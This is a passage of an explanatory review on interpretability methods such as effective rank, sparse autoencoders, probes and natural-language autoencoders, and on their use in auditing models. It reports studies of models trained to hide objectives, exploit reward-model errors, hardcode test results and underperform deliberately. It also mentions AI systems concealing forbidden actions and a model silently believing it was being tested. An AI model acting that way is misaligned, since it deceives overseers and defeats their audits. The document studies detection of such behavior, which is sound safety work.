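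Interventions don't fully solve the problem, because researchers often choose what to intervene on by looking for high variance. A strong intervention on one feature can also override another that would normally affect the answer. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing a system's behavior as completely as possible and checking which parts the known features explain. In the small network, this would quickly show that changing the easy feature never changes the answer to the hard question, so something else must determine that answer. It is far harder to describe a language model's behavior completely.

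A search for published replies to the two papers found no criticism. In a post on a neuroscience lab's blog, Bakhtiari (2024) discusses the first paper and asks how such biases affect later behavior in brains and networks. Lampinen and colleagues themselves raise the objection that "bias" may be the wrong word, since differences in variance have real consequences. They trained new classifiers on a network's activations to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. When both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy feature. Variance can therefore help predict what another system will learn from a network, even when it is a poor guide to what the network itself computes.

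### Less noise or lost information

Researchers disagree about whether a low effective rank is good. Du, Dong and Ning (2025), in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, treat it as a sign of less noise. They studied Huginn-3.5B, a language model that reasons by repeatedly updating its hidden activations instead of writing out its steps. Its activations had a lower effective rank when it went on to answer school math and programming problems correctly. They also had higher entropy, which Du and colleagues interpret as richer information.

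The entropy and effective rank in these two results must describe different aspects of the activations. Roy and Vetterli's effective rank is the exponential of an entropy, so the two statistics would rise and fall together if both used the same shares.

In *Dense Feature Learning via Linear Structure Preservation in Medical Data*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view. They regard a low effective rank as a collapse that can hide clinically important patterns, so they train their model to spread variance evenly across dimensions. The model's effective rank was 86.4, compared with 38.2 for a model trained in the standard way to predict labels. The training therefore achieved its aim, but the higher rank doesn't show that the extra dimensions mean anything to a doctor. Zhang and colleagues say their approach makes features more interpretable, but they evaluated it on the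 geometry of the activations and on prediction tasks, without human participants.

Either interpretation can be correct, depending on the case. In the example with 90% and 10% of the variance, removing the second direction lowers the effective rank from 1.38 to 1, whether that direction held noise or the answer to the hard question. Removing it makes the layer cleaner in the first case but leaves the network unable to answer the question in the second.

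A measure based on performance avoids part of this problem. *Estimating the Effective Rank of Vision Transformers via Low-Rank Factorization* (Zerihun, 2025) defines effective rank as the range of ranks at which a compressed model reaches 85–95% of the original's accuracy. Zerihun replaced the weight matrices of a vision transformer with products of two thinner matrices and trained the result to imitate the original. The range was about 16 to 34. A direction counts toward this effective rank only if it helps the compressed model perform, however much variance it has. But the compressed model has learned new weights, so its effective rank indicates how few dimensions are enough for the task, not how many the original uses. Zerihun also ran the experiment only once, on one model and one data set.

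### Evidence from people

A literature search found no study that compares effective rank with people's ability to recognize, describe or predict anything about a network. It is therefore unknown whether a low effective rank goes with better or worse understanding. Effective rank describes a whole layer or set of activations, so researchers can't use it to predict which features within a layer will be easier to understand. At most, it could help them choose between layers, models or stages of training.

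Having fewer dimensions may help people understand a model. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021), people tried to reproduce a target image by adjusting the dimensions that an image-generating model uses. Those who felt they understood the dimensions could set each one in a single pass through the list. The study suggests that 100 dimensions may be too many for human working memory, unless a person has to consider only a few at a time. But the number of dimensions a person has to adjust isn't the same as effective rank. A model with 100 dimensions could have an effective rank of about 2 if two of them accounted for nearly all the variance, and a person might still need the other 98 to reproduce the image.

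*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) provides the closest human evidence on variance. It uses a set of sparse dimensions to describe how image networks judge which object is the odd one out, and another set to describe how people do. Experts rated how interpretable the dimensions were and found fewer interpretable ones for the networks than for people. The uninterpretable dimensions accounted for 8.02% of the variance for the network VGG-16 and 3.83% for people. Most of the variance was therefore in dimensions the experts could interpret, but the study did not test whether those dimensions explained most of what the network did.

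Researchers could begin testing effective rank with the pointing and description scores that Colin and colleagues collected for six vision transformers. They could compute effective rank for the layer that participants studied in each model and check whether it predicts the scores. They would have to choose a formula in advance, and six models would be too few for a firm answer.

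## Sparse features in the hands of auditors

An auditor's job is more open-ended than most tasks researchers have given people so far. Someone examining a language model before its release may not know whether anything is wrong with it, or which features to look at. Laypeople pricing apartments could miss the mistakes of even a two-input model. Sparse autoencoders are meant to narrow an auditor's search to a short list of described features.

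### Four teams and a hidden objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to have a bad objective, then had people audit it. A second network, called a reward model, often scores a language model's answers during training, and these scores contain systematic errors. The researchers taught their model about such errors and trained it to exploit some of them and not to reveal its objective.

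Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. Between them, the successful teams used sparse autoencoder features, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. A feature's description could suggest a topic to search for in the data, where a team might find more direct evidence.

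We can't tell how much the features contributed, because every team that could look inside the model also had its training data. Four teams are also too few to show that either kind of access mattered. If only one team fails, and for unrelated reasons, it will be the team with restricted access a quarter of the time. A better test would give many similar teams the same training data and only half of them the features.

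Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) point out in *AuditBench* that such a test would be expensive and that people can't audit the same model again once they know the answer. They also cite a game by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which prompting alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. This is more evidence that access to a model's internals or training data could help, but it isn't specific to sparse features.

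### An automated auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an agent, a language model that can use tools and decide what to do next. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors that it tended not to disclose. One behavior was subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was writing code that contained the expected test results instead of solving the problem.

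The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had an additional tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They used another language model to generate many varied inputs, and none used the audited model's activations. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit for any type of model.

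Sparse features did help in one case. Some models were skeptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. In one of these models, the agent found the behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. Features for AI governance and criticism of government had led it to ask about AI policy. However, with each of three other tools, it found the behavior in 14 or 15 of the 16 runs.

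A suggestive feature wasn't always enough to identify a model's problem. For the model that cheated on coding tests, the autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code and failed to identify the cheating. Guessing a problem from a feature is much harder than recognizing that the feature fits a problem already known.

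The volume of output may also have been an obstacle. The tool collected the 50 strongest features at each token of 50 prompts. If each prompt were 20 tokens long, the tool would produce 50,000 entries. The raw output was too long and noisy for the agent, so another language model filtered out grammatical features and tokens whose features had no common theme. A low L0 keeps the list for each token short, but an auditor still has to read the lists for many tokens.

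This test of sparse features had limitations. The agent could not choose which prompts to run through the autoencoder. The autoencoder may also have lacked features for what the hidden training added, because the company Goodfire had trained it on the original Llama. A skilled person might make better use of the same features than Claude Haiku 4.5 did, though the competing tools had to work with the same agent.

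The agent's success rate also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over tools, it was 51.3% on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The researchers added all the behaviors deliberately, and faults that arise in ordinary training could be easier or harder to find.

### Well described but hard to steer with

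After finding a feature, an auditor may test it by steering, which adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model generates text. If the feature represents cake, strengthening it should make the model write about cake.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether autoencoders with better-described features were also better for steering. They trained 90 autoencoders, covering three language models, five training methods and six levels of L0. They measured interpretability with the automated score, which tests whether a description predicts when a feature fires. A language model rated each steered output from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction and whether it read fluently. The steering score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

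They compared the two rankings with Kendall's coefficient, which considers every possible pair of autoencoders. A pair agrees if the autoencoder with the higher interpretability score also has the higher steering score, and disagrees if it has the lower one. Without ties, the coefficient is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreeing pairs} - \text{disagreeing pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Suppose three autoencoders, A, B and C, rank in that order for interpretability but in the order A, C, B for steering. The two rankings agree on the order of A–B and A–C but not B–C, so the coefficient is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

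The 90 autoencoders form 4,005 pairs, and the coefficient was 0.298. Ignoring ties, the two rankings agreed on about 2,599 pairs and disagreed on 1,406. Always choosing the autoencoder with the better descriptions would therefore have identified the better one for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

The agreement was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders:

| L0 | Kendall's coefficient |
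|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
| 520 | −0.22 |
| 820 | −0.05 |

Only the value for an L0 of 50 is statistically significant. Each row covers 15 autoencoders from three language models, so differences between the models may explain some of the agreement. Still, descriptions may be a better guide to steering when few features are active. The table doesn't show whether sparser autoencoders were better for steering overall.

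Steering with these features mostly worked badly. The average score for each language model was between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2. Wang and colleagues raised the averages to between 0.29 and 0.40 by selecting features that strongly affected how confident the model was about its next token. They found a coefficient of −0.07 between interpretability and the improvement from this selection, and concluded that the link between interpretability and usefulness disappears for the most effective features.

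That conclusion goes too far because it relies on improvement measured as a percentage of the original score. An autoencoder that goes from 0.10 to 0.30 improves by 200%, while one that goes from 0.20 to 0.50 improves by only 150% but is still better for steering. Interpretability could be unrelated to the percentage improvement and still predict the final score.

### Finding a feature and changing it

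Researchers usually find features by looking for ones that are active when a behavior occurs. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows why this method can fail to predict the effect of changing a feature.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and the second is 0 on every prompt the researchers collect. Model A's output is $x_1$ and model B's is $x_1 + 5x_2$. Both models give the same outputs on all the prompts, so any score computed from those activations and outputs will be the same. But adding 1 to the second coordinate raises model B's output by 5 and has no effect on model A's.

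The gradient of the output reveals this difference. If $H$ is the activation, $F$ is the output and $\Delta$ is the change that the researchers make, the average effect is approximately

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big]$$

In the example, $\Delta$ is (0, 1) and the gradients are (1, 0) and (1, 5), which gives effects of 0 and 5. Researchers who have the weights can calculate these effects with one backward pass per prompt, which training also uses to work out how to adjust the weights.

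Guo and colleagues compared gradients with probes, which here are linear formulas that predict the output from a feature's activity, on four combinations of language model and autoencoder. When they switched off single features that had some effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91–97% of cases, and the probe in 17–35%. The probe did worse than guessing, but not necessarily because it usually predicted the wrong direction. It read only the last token, so it predicted no change for a feature that was active only earlier in the text.

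In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature with the highest discovery score had almost no effect. Switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability to 40.3%, even though it changed the activations much less. The researchers chose this example after seeing their results, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

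Sparsity and the automated score have the same limitation because both depend only on when a feature is active. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) also includes a preliminary report that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer behavior. For an auditor with access to the weights, a good description is therefore a reason to test a feature, and the gradient is a first test that takes little compute. The gradient is exact only for very small changes, so the auditor still has to make the full-size change and observe its effect.

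### Simple probes

Some oversight tasks involve looking for something specific, such as requests for help with a crime. For these tasks, the obvious alternative to a sparse autoencoder is a linear probe trained directly on the activations. The probe learns one weight for each coordinate from labeled examples and adds up the weighted coordinates.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two approaches on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on a front page. They expected autoencoder features to help most when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or sometimes mislabeled, because a probe built on the right concepts should need less evidence.

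To make the comparison fair, the study simulated a researcher who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on a validation set. Adding autoencoder probes to the researcher's options did not improve average results. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would have chosen an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on new examples would have fallen slightly. Adding the probes did not help on average when data was scarce or unbalanced either. In a separate comparison with partly wrong labels, autoencoder probes did no better than ordinary ones.

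Autoencoder probes often did worse than ordinary ones when the new examples differed from the training examples. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. It did not fire on the French phrase. Its English examples would have supported a simple and convincing description, but the feature was narrower than the concept of a living room.

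Autoencoders with a higher L0 generally produced better probes. This fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's estimate that many public autoencoders have an L0 that is too low, and it is evidence against choosing the sparsest autoencoder for this kind of work.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a task closer to oversight, detecting harmful intent in user prompts that differed from the training examples. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which also needed little compute. Partly because of this result, the team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders. Linear probes also use a model's internals, so these results are evidence against sparse features but not against interpretability in general.

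### Known and unknown problems

A probe needs labeled examples, so someone has to know what to look for. Defenders of sparse autoencoders argue that the tools are mainly useful for finding problems nobody has thought of. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument.

This could also explain why a feature can be useful for one purpose and poor for another. A feature that misses most texts about dogs is a poor detector, but if an auditor had no reason to suspect that dogs mattered, a single activation could be enough to suggest it. Gaps caused by sparsity do less harm when the auditor uses features as leads and doesn't assume a concept is absent because its feature is inactive.

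Kantamneni and colleagues found some evidence for this view in their own data. One task was to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, using a well-known set of labels. A feature that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text often did not match the labels, and many of the mismatched sentences were in fact ungrammatical. Three language models then classified 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from the label on 25%. On those sentences, the single feature matched the corrected labels better than an ordinary probe did.

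Another task was to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's. One feature did this fairly well but fired mainly on periods and other punctuation. The researchers found that ChatGPT's texts were more likely to end with a period and the human texts with a space. A detector trained on this data could have scored well while learning little about writing.

The researchers later showed that ordinary probes could have led to both discoveries. For the second, they ran a probe over millions of tokens of other text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. This weakens the case for autoencoders, although by then the researchers already knew what the problem was. They acknowledge that autoencoders have the practical advantage of ready-made descriptions and can separate influences that a single probe would combine. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they say that more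 ambitious work on autoencoders is reasonable, but that this doesn't mean current ones are great.

AuditBench is a fairer test of discovery, because the agent started each investigation without knowing the answer. The AI regulation case shows that sparse features can lead to an unknown problem, but other tools found more such problems overall.

Autoencoders may also miss the features that matter most for discovering unknown problems, which may well involve something rare. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests on artificial data, most types of autoencoder recovered little beyond some common features.

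### From sparse parts to written explanations

A newer approach translates activations into ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Both copies received a higher reward when the reconstruction was more accurate. The explanation has to be text, but it doesn't have to use a small number of features.

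Agents with this tool did better than the baselines at investigating an intentionally misaligned model, and could succeed without the model's training data. The researchers also used the tool at Anthropic in a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. It indicated that the model sometimes believed, without saying so, that it was being tested, and other methods supported this finding.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In December 2026 it was focusing more on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

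Besides the difficulty of the original goal, Lindsey gives two reasons why the team wants useful tools soon. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so overseers may learn less from reading what a model writes. AI systems have also carried out real cyberattacks and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this behavior. Neither reason is evidence about whether sparse features help people understand a model.

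Some of Anthropic's monitors for its deployed models now use tools that turn activations into text, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defense. Their explanations are easier to read than a list of features, but they can be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reward an explanation for helping to rebuild the activation, not directly for being true or understandable. So an auditor who reads a clear sentence about what a model believes still needs other evidence that the model believes it.
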